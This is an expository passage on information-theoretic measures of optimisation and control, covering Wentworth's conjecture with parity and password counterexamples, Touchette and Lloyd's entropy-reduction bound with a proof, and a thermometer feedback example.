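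This measure uses only the order of the outcomes. Picking a letter from the top 1/128 counts as seven bits whether letters differ by twenty points of attendance or by a hundredth of a point. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers ways to include the size of the differences, but finds that one depends on how bad the worst outcome is, even if that outcome never happens, and another depends on the arbitrary scale of the values.

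John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, asked how many bits of optimisation an actor can gain by observing one bit. He measures optimisation by the range of outcomes the actor can bring about. Suppose she is given a random goal and acts on it. Her bits of optimisation are the mutual information between goal and outcome when she uses the best possible strategy, which is how much someone who sees only the outcome learns about the goal on average. If she can reliably produce any of eight outcomes, she has three bits of optimisation. Wentworth conjectured that observing n more bits about her surroundings adds at most n bits.

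Simple cases fit the conjecture. Suppose a light is on when exactly one of two switches is up. A person controls one switch, and the other, in a different room, is equally likely to be up or down. If she cannot see the other switch, the light is on half the time whatever she does, so she has zero bits of optimisation. If she can see it, she gains one bit of information and can turn the light on or off at will, which is one bit of optimisation.

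But a machine that checks parity is a counterexample to the conjecture. The machine accepts a binary number with 100 digits. It displays the number if the last digit matches a hidden digit, and otherwise displays zero. Someone who doesn't know the hidden digit gets her number displayed half the time, which gives her 50 bits of optimisation on average. If she knows it, she must use it as the last digit but can choose the other 99 freely, so she gets about 99 bits, which is about 49 more from observing a single bit.

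Learning a password has a much larger effect. Suppose a machine displays a million-bit message of the user's choice if she enters the right 50-bit password, and otherwise displays zero. If she has to guess the password, her chance of being right is about one in 10¹⁵, so the expected number of bits of her message displayed is about a billionth. Observing the password's 50 bits therefore gives her a million bits of optimisation, or 20,000 for each bit observed.

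### Touchette and Lloyd's bound

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd consider a controller that acts on a system to reduce its entropy, the uncertainty about its state. They prove that if the controller observes I bits about the state before acting, it can reduce the entropy by at most I bits more than it could without observation.

In one example, a system is equally likely to be in state 0 or state 1, and a controller can either leave the state alone or flip it. Without observation, both actions leave the state as uncertain as before. A controller that observes the state can flip it whenever it is 1, so the state always ends up at 0 and one bit of observation removes one bit of entropy.

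Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, give a short proof. Let X be the state before the action, X′ the state after it and C the controller's observation. Let R be the largest reduction in entropy that any fixed action can achieve, from any starting distribution. After the observation the remaining uncertainty is H(X|C), and the action can reduce it by at most R. Someone who does not know C is at least as uncertain about the final state, so

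H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − R.

Subtracting from H(X) gives H(X) − H(X′) ≤ R + I(X;C).

Suppose a room's temperature differs from its target by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and the thermometer's error also has a standard deviation of 1 degree. If a controller adjusts the temperature by the full measured difference, it replaces the original difference with the thermometer's error, so the standard deviation stays at 1 degree. If it adjusts by half the measured difference, the standard deviation falls to 0.71 degrees. This reduces the entropy of the difference by half a bit, which is exactly the information in the reading. In general, the best fraction to adjust by is τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ is the standard deviation of the original difference and σ is that of the thermometer's error. This is the same weight as in the posterior-mean formula for Bayesian correction.

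The bound applies to a single action. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the multi-step version very weak because it leaves out the correlations between earlier measurements and the current action. Touchette and Lloyd handle repeated observation by counting only the information each new observation adds to the earlier ones. This is the same conditional information that determines how much a second trial is worth. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis from entropy to general convex cost functions.

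### Why a few bits can be worth so much

The password machine does not violate Touchette and Lloyd's bound, which limits how much less uncertain the final state can become. Without the password, the display almost certainly shows zero, so there is hardly any uncertainty to remove. The password greatly increases the number of different states the user can choose between, which is what Wentworth counts.

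Another lock shows why R has to cover every starting distribution. Suppose a memory holds a million random bits, and entering the right 50-bit password resets them all to zero. Someone who knows the password removes a million bits of entropy after observing only 50. Someone who enters a fixed guess removes almost none on average, but if the password were certain to equal that guess, the same action would remove the full million. Because R covers that case too, it is already a million bits, and the bound holds. The lock's mechanism erases the memory, and knowing the password only lets the user trigger it.

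The √(I/2) ceiling also holds, because it limits the gain as a fraction of the difference between the best and worst outcomes. If that difference is a million pounds, one bit can be worth up to £590,000. A bit's value depends on how the choice affects the outcome, and it can be very small. In Marklund and colleagues' model, a designer may need millions of bits to make an AI system's objective safe.

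Fifty bits are enough only for someone who already knows what the password opens and how to enter it, and that knowledge is part of her prior. She may be able to work out the password from an encrypted copy, because the copy already contains the information. With nothing to work from, no amount of calculation improves her first guess. She can try one password after another, but then she is getting new information from the lock, since each rejection rules out one password.
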